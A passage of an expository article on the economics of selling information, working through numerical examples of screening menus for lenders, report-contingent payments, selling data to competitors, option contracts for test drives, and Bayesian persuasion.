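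The extra products add very little to the seller's earnings in this example. A seller offering only full information would charge 0.167, sell to 58 percent of lenders and earn 0.0962 per lender. Offering the continuum of tests raises earnings to 0.0969 per lender, less than 1 percent more. The seller then charges about 0.169 for full information and sells at least some information to 64 percent of lenders. As a result, some lenders get worse information than they would have under the single price, and others get some instead of none.

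Zhong also considers buyers who have better data of their own, so that more of them hold beliefs near 0 or 1. In symmetric markets, the seller then gives a buyer with any particular belief at least as much information as before, and the buyer keeps at least as much surplus. Improving the products sold to confident buyers is more profitable when there are more of them, so the seller improves those products and has to leave less confident buyers a larger rent.

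### Paying after the report

All of these menus charge a fixed price before the buyer learns anything. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme, 2012) lets the payment depend on what the seller discloses. If the buyer's type is unrelated to the state, every type expects to make the same payment, so the seller can do no better than a menu of signals at fixed prices, even with several rounds of payment and disclosure. But buyers with different beliefs about the state expect to pay different amounts under the same contract. The seller can use that difference to tell them apart, and rewriting beliefs as stakes no longer gives an equivalent problem.

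The contract that charged lenders 0.36 after a good report and 0.16 after a bad one came from solving two equations, one for each lender. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a single contract for full information can take the whole surplus whenever no type's beliefs are a weighted sum of the other types' beliefs. This requires at least as many states as types. A third lender at 0.5 would expect to pay 0.26 under the same contract and keep a rent of 0.24.

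If the seller knows the stakes, two contracts are enough, however many different beliefs lenders hold. Both provide full information, but one charges 1 if the borrower will default and the other charges 1 if the borrower will repay. A lender who believes the borrower will repay with probability p expects to pay 1 − p under the first and p under the second. It chooses the cheaper one, so its expected payment is min(p, 1 − p), which is what the information is worth to it. In effect, the lender tells the seller whether it was going to lend, and pays 1 each time the information prevents a mistake.

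The payments become stranger when the buyer privately knows the stakes. In an example from Babaioff and colleagues, one of two keys opens a box. One buyer values the contents at 3 and thinks the first key is right with probability 0.4. Another values them at 5 and puts the probability at 0.6. Knowing the right key is worth 1.2 to the first buyer and 2 to the second. The seller can collect both amounts in expectation with one contract, which charges 3.6 if the first key is right and pays the buyer 0.4 if the second is.

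The payments grow as the buyers' beliefs get closer together. Suppose the buyers' probabilities for one of the keys are 0.50002 and 0.49998. A fixed price would earn 1.5 of the total surplus of 2. To collect the remaining 0.5, the seller has to charge about 12,500 for one answer and pay out about 12,500 for the other. (Babaioff and colleagues print figures twice as large, but these follow from their equations.) If the seller were wrong about a buyer's belief by just 0.001, the buyer's expected payment would be off by 25, more than ten times what the information is worth on average. If the buyers' beliefs were identical, the scheme would be impossible and revenue would fall to 1.5.

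Paying afterwards also gives the buyer a reason to leave without paying. A lender who has learned that the borrower will default no longer needs the seller and owes it 1. Quoting the price before the report doesn't help, because a price that depends on the state reveals the state. The seller could take a large deposit and refund whatever the buyer doesn't owe, but only if its customers can put down many times the product's value.

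Chen, Xu and Zheng (2019), in *Selling Information Through Consulting*, find the best scheme when both sides have limited budgets. The buyer reports its type and deposits its whole budget. The seller recommends an action, then either keeps the deposit or returns it with the seller's own budget added. This is less extreme than a payment of 12,500, but few clients would accept such a contract from a consultant. If the buyer's type is unrelated to the state and the seller knows the buyer's budget, an ordinary fee paid in advance is optimal.

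This problem also arises in auctions, where Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller can use correlation between bidders' private information to take all of their surplus. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls such results a puzzle, since they suggest that private information is often worth nothing to the person who has it. Risk aversion, limited liability, tight budgets, collusion and competition can each prevent the seller from taking all the surplus, and the paper shows that enough uncertainty about buyers' beliefs does too.

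A seller can get part of the benefit without deposits or rebates. In another example from Babaioff and colleagues, recast for lenders, a lender earns 1 on a good loan, loses 8 on a bad one, earns 1 by refusing a bad borrower and earns nothing by refusing a good one. Half the lenders put the chance of default at 0.4 and half at 0.6. Without more information, all of them would refuse the loan. Full information is worth 0.6 to the first group and 0.4 to the second, so the best fixed price for full information is 0.4, which everyone pays.

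The seller can instead offer a choice between full information for 0.533 and a free first report. The free report identifies five out of six bad borrowers, and the lender then pays 0.80 for a second report on any borrower the first didn't identify. The more pessimistic lenders expect to need the second report half the time, so they pay 0.40 on average. The others would need it two thirds of the time, at an average cost of 0.533, so they may as well buy full information at the start. Revenue rises to 0.467 out of a possible 0.50, and no lender gains by walking away. Babaioff and colleagues prove that the seller can't collect the full 0.50 in this example without deposits or rebates.

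The lenders with clean and troubled files make worse decisions under the original menu because the seller has to charge a fixed price for a signal that doesn't depend on what is in their files. That menu wastes 0.016 per lender because some good loans are not made. If the seller can let the payment depend on its report, or sell a flag for misleading files before the lenders open them, it earns 0.26 and wastes nothing, though the lenders still keep no surplus. Neither change helps with buyers who share a belief and differ only in their stakes, because they have no data of their own for the seller to correct and they all expect the same payment. The noise in their signals still causes a real loss.

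## What if the seller also gains or loses from the buyer's decision?

So far, the credit bureau has cared only about its fees. A bank that sells its records on a borrower to a rival lender must also consider that the sale helps a competitor lend well. An online marketplace has the same problem when it sells demand data to a merchant that competes with the marketplace's own shop. *Selling Information to a Competitor* starts from that case and adds a cost, c, to the lender model. Each correct decision still earns the lender 1, but it also costs the seller c.

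### Selling to a rival

Suppose a report raises the lender's chance of deciding correctly by 0.2. The lender will pay at most 0.2 for it, and the seller expects to lose 0.2c when the lender uses it, so the seller gains at most 0.2(1 − c). The same reasoning applies to every report and every lender. If c is at least 1, the most a lender will pay never exceeds the seller's expected loss, so the seller can't do better than to sell nothing.

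If c is below 1, the lender gains more from a report than the seller loses, so a sale can still be profitable. The seller's expected profit from each lender is

(1 − c) × value of the report − the lender's rent

Competition reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Rent therefore takes away a larger share of what the seller can earn, which makes distorting the low type's test more worthwhile.

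If a quarter of the lenders in the example with lenders at 0.2 and 0.7 are high types, their share is below the cutoff of 2/7, so a seller with no stake in the loans would sell everyone full information for 0.20. Full information makes the average lender right 22.5 percentage points more often, so a seller who competes with the lenders loses 0.225c and earns 0.20 − 0.225c. The menu with the x = 0.8 test brings in only 0.195. It leaves the lenders no rent, so their average improvement is also 0.195 and the competing seller earns 0.195(1 − c).

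| c | Profit from full information for everyone at 0.20 | Profit from the menu, at 0.16 and 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.1950 |
| 1/6 | 0.1625 | 0.1625 |
| 0.5 | 0.0875 | 0.0975 |
| 0.9 | −0.0025 | 0.0195 |
| 1 | −0.0250 | 0 |

At c = 0.9, the single price loses money because each high type pays 0.20 for information that costs the seller 0.27. The menu charges high types 0.30 for the same information, so it stays profitable until c reaches 1.

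More generally, the seller switches to the menu when the share of high types exceeds

0.2(1 − c) / (0.7 − 0.2c)

This is 2/7 when c is zero and 1/6 when c is 0.5. The products don't change. The low type's test still clears 80 percent of good borrowers, because only the incentive constraints determine that figure. The high type still gets full information at every c below 1, even though improving the high type's information hurts the seller more than improving any other customer's.

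If both lenders would lend anyway, the seller gains nothing by damaging the test, and competition makes the seller more willing to drop the low type. With lenders at 0.7 and 0.9, the seller serves only the high types if they make up more than a third of the market when c is zero, or more than a fifth when c is 0.5.

In both markets, a higher c can only lower the lenders' average accuracy. If the seller prefers a more accurate menu at a high c, it would prefer that menu even more strongly at a low c, where accuracy hurts it less.

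### A rival among many lenders

When lenders' beliefs are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the competing seller again offers only full information. At price T, lenders between T and 1 − T buy, and their total improvement in accuracy is 1/4 − T². Profit is therefore

T(1 − 2T) − c(1/4 − T²)

which is highest at T = 1/(2(2 − c)). The price is 0.25 when c is zero, 1/3 when c is 0.5, and close to 0.5 when c is close to 1. The share of lenders who buy falls from a half to a third and then towards nothing, and profit falls from 0.125 to 0.042 and then to zero.

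With other populations, strong competition can remove the partial test from the menu. *Selling Information to a Competitor* gives an example in which the number of lenders peaks gently around beliefs of 0.125 and 0.625. Without competition, the best menu includes a test that clears 78 percent of good borrowers, for lenders with beliefs between about 0.22 and 0.38. At c = 0.95, the seller offers only full information, at a price of 0.476, to the few lenders whose beliefs are within 0.024 of even odds. In any population whose density is smooth and never zero, the seller offers only full information once competition is strong enough.

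This result differs from the two-type case, where competition favoured the partial test. Nobody there had a belief between 0.2 and 0.7, and the seller could charge each type exactly what its product was worth. With a continuous spread of beliefs, a partial test priced for the lender at 0.25 also attracts the lender at 0.3, who gains 20 percent more than the price. At c = 0.95, the seller loses money on that lender, as it does on any buyer who gains over 5 percent more than it pays.

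The rule that a seller should withhold its data once c reaches 1 depends on the buyer and seller agreeing about how useful the data are. Suppose a lender thinks a type of borrower repays 70 percent of the time, but the seller knows it is 90 percent. The lender would pay 0.30 for full information, which would correct its decision only one time in ten. The seller would lose 0.1c on average, so selling is profitable until c reaches 3.

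The harm in the model is also a fixed amount per correct decision. If better information leads a rival to cut its prices or enter a new market, the harm depends on how both firms respond, so the withholding rule and the argument for one-sided tests may not hold.

### Paying for the decision

The competing seller can only set a price in advance. *Selling Information while Being an Interested Party* (Castiglioni, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2023) also lets the seller pay the buyer after the buyer acts, and allows the seller to prefer any action in any state. The buyer picks an item from a menu, pays for it, receives a signal and acts. The seller's payment then depends on both the signal and the action.

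They prove that an optimal strategy for the seller is to collect the buyer's entire budget at the start and pay money back only if the buyer takes the recommended action. Raising the initial payment and the repayment by the same amount makes no difference to a buyer who complies, but it makes any other action more expensive. They suggest, for example, a deposit that the buyer gets back if it acts within agreed rules. Chen and colleagues, who studied deposits for sellers with no stake in the decision, point out that a deposit also verifies a budget the seller can't observe, because a buyer with 50 dollars can't deposit 100.

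Such contracts can make a sale profitable even when c is above 1. Suppose c is 1.5 and the lender is at 0.7. Without a contract, the lender is right 70 percent of the time, which costs the seller 1.05. The seller could take a deposit of 0.3, recommend the wrong decision every time, and pay the lender 1 for following the recommendation. A lender who complies ends up with 0.7. One who does the opposite is always right but loses the deposit, so it also gets 0.7, as does a lender who never signs. The seller pays a net 0.7 and avoids a loss of 1.05. A competition authority might object to this arrangement between two banks, but the example shows how much the withholding result depends on flat prices.

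Offering a menu also makes the seller's problem computationally easier. Castiglioni and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the best menu, but prove that even getting arbitrarily close to the best profit is computationally hard if the seller must give every buyer the same signal. A menu helps because a buyer's choice reveals something about their type.

### When the decision is whether to buy the seller's own product

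A car dealer who offers a test drive gives the buyer information about whether the car suits them, and profits only if they buy it. The dealer doesn't see what the buyer concludes from the drive, but can decide how long it lasts and what it includes.

If buyers knew nothing about their own tastes beforehand, the dealer could charge everyone an entry fee equal to the average gain from trade, let them learn everything, and then sell the car at cost. Buyers would buy exactly when the car was worth more to them than to the dealer, and the dealer would keep the whole gain. In practice, some buyers arrive more hopeful than others, so a fee low enough for the doubtful ones to accept leaves the hopeful ones with a rent.

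*Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction* (Eső and Szentes, 2007) found that the seller should still disclose everything, but sell it through a menu of option contracts. Each contract has an upfront fee and a price at which the buyer can purchase the good after learning its value. Contracts with larger fees have lower purchase prices. Buyers who expect to want the good choose a larger fee because they expect to use the option, while more doubtful buyers choose a smaller fee to risk less upfront.

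An example from Li and Shi (2017), in *Discriminatory Information Disclosure*, gives a sense of the numbers. The car is worth 0.5 to the dealer. It may be worth anything up to 1 to a buyer, or less than nothing if the buyer would find it a nuisance. The most hopeful buyer thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the most doubtful thinks the same of every value between −1 and 1, and there are many buyers in between. With full disclosure, the best menu includes these contracts:

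| Buyer | Range of possible values | Upfront fee | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most doubtful | −1 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.750 |
| Middling | −0.33 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.625 |
| Most hopeful | 0 to 1 | 0.089 | 0.500 |

The most hopeful buyer can buy the car at cost, so this buyer buys whenever the sale is efficient and keeps a rent of 0.036. The dealer charges doubtful buyers more than cost, which prevents some efficient sales but makes the contracts meant for them less attractive to hopeful buyers. On average the dealer earns 0.073 per buyer out of a possible 0.094.

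To show that full disclosure was best, Eső and Szentes separated what a buyer learns from what the buyer already expected. They measured the new information as a percentile of the values the buyer had thought possible, so a value in the top tenth is equally surprising to a hopeful buyer and a doubtful one. They then imagined a seller who could see that percentile. This seller should earn at least as much as the real one, since it could always ignore the percentile. Under certain conditions, the real seller earns exactly as much by offering the option menu. Buyers then earn a rent only from what they knew at the start, not from what the seller lets them learn.

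With several bidders, the menu becomes what Eső and Szentes call a handicap auction. Each bidder first buys a handicap, and smaller handicaps cost more. The bidders then learn their values and bid, and the winner pays the second-highest bid plus their own handicap.

### Which signals may the seller use?

In the car example, Li and Shi found that the dealer can do better than full disclosure by letting every buyer learn only whether the car is worth more than 0.5 to them, and charging 0.75. The chance of this good news is 50 percent for the most hopeful buyer and 25 percent for the most doubtful. But every buyer who gets good news thinks all values between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, so they expect the car to be worth 0.75 to them and will pay that much. All the efficient sales take place, no buyer keeps any rent, and the dealer earns the full 0.094, 29 percent more than with full disclosure.

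This looks impossible if the seller in Eső and Szentes's thought experiment could earn only 0.073. But their comparison covers only signals built from the percentile. Consider two ways to inform the most doubtful buyer. The dealer could reveal whether the car is worth more than 0.5, or whether its value is in the top quarter of what this buyer thought possible. For the most doubtful buyer, these are the same signal. They differ for the most hopeful buyer who pretends to be doubtful:

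| Signal | Chance of good news for the impostor | Average value after good news | Impostor's gain at a price of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value above 0.5 | 50% | 0.750 | 0 |
| Value in the buyer's own top quarter | 25% | 0.875 | 0.031 |

With the percentile signal, every buyer is equally likely to get good news, but the news means something better to a hopeful buyer, so the dealer has to leave that buyer a rent. The direct signal gives the hopeful buyer good news more often, but it is no better than the good news other buyers get. The x = 0.8 test for lenders was also a direct signal, because its reports depended on the borrower and not on what the lender expected.

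So the disagreement is about which signals the seller may use. Full disclosure is best if the seller can only release signals made from the percentile, but Li and Shi show that it is generally not best if the seller can make a coarser signal from the value itself. They think the second assumption is more natural. A test drive based on percentiles would have to adjust itself to the buyer's true expectations, which the dealer doesn't know, and the buyer would have to trust that the dealer wasn't learning them.

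The distinction disappears when the seller's information is unrelated to what the buyer already knows. Eső and Szentes give the example of a buyer who knows a car's make, age and mileage but not its colour. If taste in colours is unrelated to those other features, everything the seller reveals is new, and full disclosure remains optimal. Full disclosure also remains optimal if the seller must reveal either everything or nothing, according to the talk slides for *Optimal Discriminatory Disclosure* (2018).

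### Different signals for different buyers

In the car example, all buyers got the same signal, but Li and Shi's general method gives different buyers different signals. With a limited number of types, it is enough to make the signal coarser for the least hopeful one. Suppose there are two buyers, the most hopeful and the most doubtful in the table, and the doubtful one is again offered a fee of 0.016 and a later price of 0.75. The dealer now tells the doubtful buyer only whether the car is worth more than 0.75, and raises that buyer's later price to 0.80. A fully informed buyer would stop buying at values between 0.75 and 0.80. The doubtful buyer can't tell those values from higher ones, and still buys whenever the news is good because the car's average value is then 0.875.

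The doubtful buyer gets good news one time in eight, so the higher price costs them 0.00625 on average, and the dealer cuts their fee by the same amount to compensate. A hopeful buyer who took this contract would get good news one time in four, so they would pay 0.0125 more on average but save only 0.00625 on the fee. The contract is now less attractive to the hopeful buyer, so the dealer can charge the hopeful buyer 0.00625 more for their own. The same sales take place as before.

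Under full disclosure, the later price determines both which sales take place and what the buyer pays. With a coarse signal, the cutoff determines which sales take place, so the seller can set the price separately. Li and Shi use this to show that the seller can improve on full disclosure with any number of buyer types. If types form a continuous range, the argument requires a somewhat stronger assumption, and every type gets a coarse signal with its own cutoff.

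In *Optimal Discriminatory Disclosure*, Guo, Li and Shi (2025) find the best signals for two types of buyer. If the buyers' values are distributed in certain ways, the hopeful buyer should learn only whether the car is worth more than the seller's cost. The doubtful buyer should learn whether its value lies in some narrower interval, which may leave out the highest values.

This sounds perverse, because the seller turns away its most enthusiastic customers. A small example shows how it can pay. The car costs the dealer 1, and its value to each buyer has these probabilities:

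| Value | Doubtful buyer | Hopeful buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 60% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 20% |

If the dealer recommends buying whenever the car is worth more than its cost, the doubtful buyer will pay up to 4.29 when the dealer recommends it. A hopeful buyer who took the same contract at that price would get a recommendation 40 percent of the time, when the car would be worth 7 on average, and would gain 1.09 on average. If the dealer instead recommends buying only when the car is worth exactly 4, and charges 4, the hopeful buyer gains nothing from buying when the dealer recommends it. When the dealer doesn't, the car is worth 2.5 on average to the hopeful buyer, who would lose money by buying at 4.

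The change costs the dealer 0.09 for each doubtful buyer, the value of the rare sale to one who would have loved the car, but lets the dealer charge each hopeful buyer 1.09 more. The two types of buyer must also get different signals. If the dealer gave everyone enough information for both contracts, an impostor would learn when the car was worth 10 and buy it for 4.

These results also depend on the rules of the contract. Guo and colleagues describe a scheme by Daniel Krähmer in which the seller secretly chooses the signal at random and makes the payment depend on that choice. The seller can then take the whole surplus, much as the lenders could with payments after the report. Guo and colleagues also cite work by Wei and Green on buyers who are free to walk away after any signal, which rules out an upfront fee. The seller then needs to offer different buyers different prices and signals.

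### Choosing the information and the menu together

A seller may also offer several versions of a good to buyers who initially have no private information. In the earlier example of product quality, one buyer valued each unit of quality at 2 and the other at 3, and the monopolist made a profit of 5 from its menu. Suppose neither buyer knows their own valuation, and the monopolist can keep them from learning it. Each then expects a unit of quality to be worth 2.5. The monopolist sells each buyer quality 2.5 for 6.25 and makes a total profit of 6.25.

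| What the monopolist does | Profit from the two buyers |
|---|---|
| Lets both learn their values, then offers a menu | 5.00 |
| Keeps both uninformed and sells one version | 6.25 |
| Charges 3.25 each before they learn, then sells quality at cost | 6.50 |

Keeping the buyers uninformed removes their rent completely and wastes only 0.25, because a quality of 2.5 isn't far from what either of them should have. The entry-fee solution, shown again in the third row, does best here, but it requires buyers to pay before they know anything, and many sellers can't ask for that.

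Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, study sellers who can't charge in advance. They show that a seller who chooses both the information and the menu always leaves some buyers unable to tell exactly what their values are, and offers few distinct items. A seller who can choose only the menu may do best to offer every type its own item, and one who can choose only the information may do best to reveal everything.

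They suppose the seller gives the same item to all buyers in a narrow band of values. Some get a slightly better item than they should and some a slightly worse one. The loss is very small, for the same reason that Mussa and Rosen's monopolist loses almost nothing from its first small cut in quality. But the seller no longer has to leave a rent to get buyers in the band to choose different items. As the band narrows, the loss shrinks faster than the saving, so the seller always gains if the band is narrow enough. A menu with a separate item for every value therefore can't be optimal, whatever the distribution of values.

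The number of items the seller needs depends on what it has to sell. In *Screening with Persuasion*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2022) study a seller with a fixed stock of goods of different qualities. If the best is three times as good as the worst, the seller needs at most three items, each of which may be a lottery over several qualities. If higher qualities are at least as plentiful as lower ones, a single item is best. A single item is also best if the seller produces the goods itself and the cost of quality rises steeply enough.

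This requires the seller to control both instruments. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026) finds that an intermediary who controls the buyers' information interferes with the seller's attempts to treat nearby types alike, and that a short menu may then do worse than one with a continuous range of qualities.

Control over information also makes simple prices work well for a seller of several products. Hart and Nisan showed that if buyers already know their values, no menu of limited size can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best revenue. *Multi-Dimensional Screening with Endogenous Information Disclosure* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2025) shows that if each buyer wants only one product, a seller who controls what buyers learn can always earn at least half of the best revenue with one price for every product, and at least three fifths with two prices.

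Suppose a traveller is choosing between two hotels. Each is equally likely to be the better match, and the better match is equally likely to be worth 60 or 140. A traveller who knew which hotel was better and how much it was worth would pay 140 only half the time, so the booking site would earn at most 70 on average. If the site reveals only which hotel is the better match, the traveller still books the right hotel and will always pay 100, which is the entire surplus.

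## How does selling a signal differ from Bayesian persuasion?

A bank that sells information to a rival cares about both the fee and the rival's decision. In Bayesian persuasion, the designer charges no fee and provides information to change what somebody does. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict.

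### The prosecutor and the judge

The prosecutor and the judge both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge earns 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor earns 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result.

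Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation doubles that figure:

| | Report says "innocent" | Report says "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is innocent | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Defendant is guilty | 0 | 1 |

Of every 100 defendants, 70 are innocent, and the investigation clears 40 of them. The other 30 innocent defendants get a guilty report, and so do all 30 guilty ones. A guilty report is therefore right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

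The judge decides 70 cases correctly, 40 acquittals and 30 convictions. She would also get 70 right by acquitting everyone, so the investigation is worth nothing to her.

### Finding the best signal

A report can raise or lower the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt, but her beliefs after all possible reports must average to 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any set of beliefs with this average can come from some investigation, so the prosecutor can choose the beliefs first and then work out an investigation that produces them.

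To choose them, plot the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief μ that the defendant is guilty. The payoff is 0 below μ = 0.5 and 1 from there on. An investigation that leads to two possible beliefs gives an average payoff on the straight line between the two corresponding points on the graph. The best he can do is therefore given by the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph, which economists call its concave envelope. Here the envelope rises in a straight line until μ = 0.5 and then stays flat:

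V(μ) = min(2μ, 1)

At μ = 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the conviction rate. The line that reaches this height joins the beliefs 0 and 0.5, which average to 0.3 only if the judge's belief is 0.5 with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the share of innocent defendants who receive a guilty report must then be 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

The persuader does best by revealing nothing if the payoff graph is concave, because no line between two points on the graph rises above it, and by revealing everything if the graph is convex. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who wants the socially best policy. The lobbyist's own ideal is a weighted average of that policy and a more extreme one. The lobbyist pays for a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and for no study if it has less, regardless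 of how extreme the other policy is.

The same method works for a seller who knows the buyer's belief. A lender's payoff without information, max(p, 1 − p), is convex and equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1, so its envelope is a flat line at 1. The seller should provide full information, and it can charge a lender with belief 0.7 a price of 0.3, the distance between the envelope and the payoff at that belief. The seller in the earlier sections distorts information only because it can't tell which lender it is dealing with, whereas the prosecutor distorts it even though he knows the judge's belief.

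### The two problems side by side

| | Prosecutor | Seller facing lenders at 0.2 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to | An investigation and an honest report | A menu of tests and prices, and honest reports |
| Who pays | Nobody | The lender, before seeing the report |
| Wants | A conviction | The fee, whatever the lender decides |
| Knows the other side's belief | Yes | No |
| Main constraint on the signal | The judge must be willing to convict after a guilty report | The high type must not prefer the cheaper test |

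Both designers need commitment, but for different reasons. If the prosecutor could report whatever he liked, he would always say "guilty", the judge would ignore him, and nobody would be convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* limits this freedom by requiring prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They also prove that a persuader who can commit does at least as well as under any other rules of communication, so their model gives an upper limit on what persuasion can achieve.

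A seller that has already collected its fee and has no stake in the decision gains nothing by lying, but it is tempted to sell more information. Suppose a low type buys the test that clears 80 percent of good borrowers for 0.16, and gets a bad report. There is still about a 5 percent chance that the borrower would repay, so the lender would pay another 0.048 to learn the truth. But if high types expected this offer, they would buy the cheap test too and wait for the upgrade, getting full information for about 0.18 on average instead of 0.30. The seller therefore has to commit to not offering the upgrade. The prosecutor doesn't need this commitment, because after either report he has nothing to gain from investigating further.

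### The prosecutor's test as a product

The judge has the same decision problem as the lender at 0.7. An innocent defendant corresponds to a borrower who will repay, and acquitting corresponds to lending. The prosecutor's investigation is then a test that clears 4/7 of good borrowers and no bad ones. QuantEcon finds that this same test is worth nothing to the high type.

A rival bank that wanted this lender to refuse as many applicants as possible would choose the same test. The rival would add false alarms until the lender was barely willing to refuse an applicant after a bad report. The lender would then do no better by following the report than by ignoring it, so the test would have no value to the lender.

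The seller also wants the low type's test to leave the high type with no gain, but only after subtracting its price. At 4/7 accuracy, a high type who bought the test would lose the full price, so the seller can make the test more accurate, up to 80 percent, where the high type breaks even.

The persuader's test clears a share (2p_H − 1) / p_H of good borrowers. The seller's formula is the same except that it divides by p_H − p_L instead of p_H. The two shares are equal when p_L is zero, since the low type would then pay nothing for the test. The persuader's formula also applies to a seller that gives away a basic test and charges for full information. To charge the high type 0.30, this seller must make the free test worth nothing to that lender, so the test can clear at most 4/7 of good borrowers.

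### Persuasion with payments

Some designers want both a fee and a particular decision. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (2019) adds payments to the persuasion model, and a small example shows how the two problems connect. Suppose the rival bank earns w each time the lender at 0.7 refuses an applicant, and can also charge for its test. If the test clears a share x of good borrowers and no bad ones, the lender refuses a share 1 − 0.7x of applicants and will pay 0.7x − 0.4 for the test. The rival's total payoff is

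w(1 − 0.7x) + (0.7x − 0.4) = w − 0.4 + 0.7(1 − w)x

If w is below 1, the rival's payoff rises with x, so it sells full information for 0.30, as a seller with no interest in the decision would. If w is above 1, the rival prefers a less accurate test. The fee is zero at x = 4/7, so a rival that can't pay the lender has to stop there, with the prosecutor's test. A rival that can pay should choose x = 0, giving the lender no information and paying it 0.40 to refuse everyone.

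So a designer who cares a lot about the decision uses persuasion only if it can't simply buy the decision it wants.

### Receivers with private information

Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their model to a receiver who has private information but can't communicate it before the sender chooses a signal. The sender then averages its payoff over the receiver's possible types and looks for the best signal as before.

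Suppose the rival bank faces equal numbers of lenders at 0.7 and 0.8. The test that clears 4/7 of good borrowers makes the lenders at 0.7 refuse 60 percent of applicants, but the lenders at 0.8 ignore it, so the average refusal rate is 30 percent. To persuade the lenders at 0.8 as well, the bank has to use a test that clears 75 percent of good borrowers. The lenders at 0.8 then refuse 40 percent of applicants and the lenders at 0.7 refuse 47.5 percent, an average of almost 44 percent.

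With the more accurate test, the lenders at 0.7 decide correctly 82.5 percent of the time instead of 70 percent. This gain is their information rent, which they receive as better information because no money changes hands. The rival would like to give them the less accurate test, but it can't stop them from choosing the more accurate one.

Free signals could not separate the lenders at 0.2 and 0.7 either. The low type accepts a degraded test because full information costs more. If both were free, every lender would take full information. Receivers choose different free signals only if they disagree about which is more useful.

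The two mirror-image tests from earlier meet this condition, since lenders below 0.5 prefer the one that never clears a bad borrower and lenders above 0.5 prefer the one that clears every good borrower. A sender could offer both for free, but it could get the same result by showing everyone a single three-grade report:

| | Top grade | Middle grade | Bottom grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower will repay | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
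| Borrower will default | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The middle grade is equally likely for good and bad borrowers, so it doesn't change anyone's belief. Lenders whose belief is below 0.5 lend only after the top grade, while those above 0.5 lend after either the middle or the top grade. Each group makes the same loans as it would with the test it prefers, so the menu adds nothing.

Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) prove in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* and its supplement that this holds for any menu when there are two states and two decisions. When lenders choose freely from the menu, the more optimistic ones must lend at least as often to both good and bad borrowers. Suppose an optimist chose a test that approved fewer bad loans than the pessimist's test. If it approved at least as many good loans, the pessimist would want it too. If it approved fewer good loans, giving those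 up to avoid bad loans would appeal even more to the pessimist, who worries more about bad loans. In either case the pessimist would switch. A single report can therefore rank borrowers from most to least promising, and each lender can decide how far down the ranking to lend.

### Many states but only two decisions

The main model in Kolotilin and colleagues has many states. In one application, a customer decides whether to buy a product at a fixed price. The product's quality is ω, and the customer gains ω − r from buying it, where r is a cost that only the customer knows. The seller of the product knows how quality is distributed and wants to make as many sales as possible.

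Suppose a signal recommends buying with probability q, and let m be the average quality when it does, multiplied by q. A customer who follows the recommendations expects to gain

m − qr

This has the same form as a sale in which the customer gives up something worth r with probability q and receives m in money, except that the customer receives information about quality instead of money. A reluctant customer, with a high r, will accept a signal that rarely recommends buying if the product is usually good when recommended.

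A customer with r = 0 would always buy and a customer with r = 1 never would, so neither gains from any signal. As with the seller of tests, this fixes the payoff at both ends of the range of types, so the average of q, with every r from 0 to 1 weighted equally, must equal the average quality. Customers need no incentive to take part, because free information can't make them worse off. They only have to be willing to follow the recommendations.

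On a graph of the customer's payoff against r, each signal is a straight line. Customers choose the signal whose line is highest at their own r, so any menu produces a convex curve that lies between the curves for no information and full information. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that a single signal shown to everyone can produce any such curve. The curve's slope determines how often each type buys, so the sender earns the same from the single signal as from the menu.

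They also describe the best signal when the sender's payoff is a weighted sum of the receiver's payoff and the probability that the receiver acts. If the distribution of types is log-concave, as the uniform and normal distributions are, the sender should reveal every quality below some threshold and say only that the others are above it.

Kolotilin and colleagues apply the result to a government that decides which media outlets to permit. If each citizen has two choices, such as supporting the government or opposing it, the best policy is the same whether citizens can follow only one outlet or as many as they like. Under some conditions, the government permits sufficiently loyal outlets and bans the rest.

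Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, study a receiver with private information about the quality itself. The receiver again has two choices, accepting or rejecting a project. Under the sender's best signal, each type accepts an interval of qualities, and a more optimistic type's interval contains those of less optimistic types. Guo and Shmaya find that the sender can't do better by first asking the receiver's type and adjusting the signal to the answer.

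The car dealer in the previous section used different signals for hopeful and doubtful buyers. According to Guo and colleagues, this raises revenue only if the dealer can also charge the two groups different prices.

### When a free menu helps

A menu of free signals can do better than a single signal when the receiver has more than two decisions. Suppose banks can refuse a loan, make a small one or make a large one, and borrowers' scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1. Each bank has its own cutoffs for making a small loan and a large loan:

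| Bank | Cutoff for a small loan | Cutoff for a large loan |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.75 |

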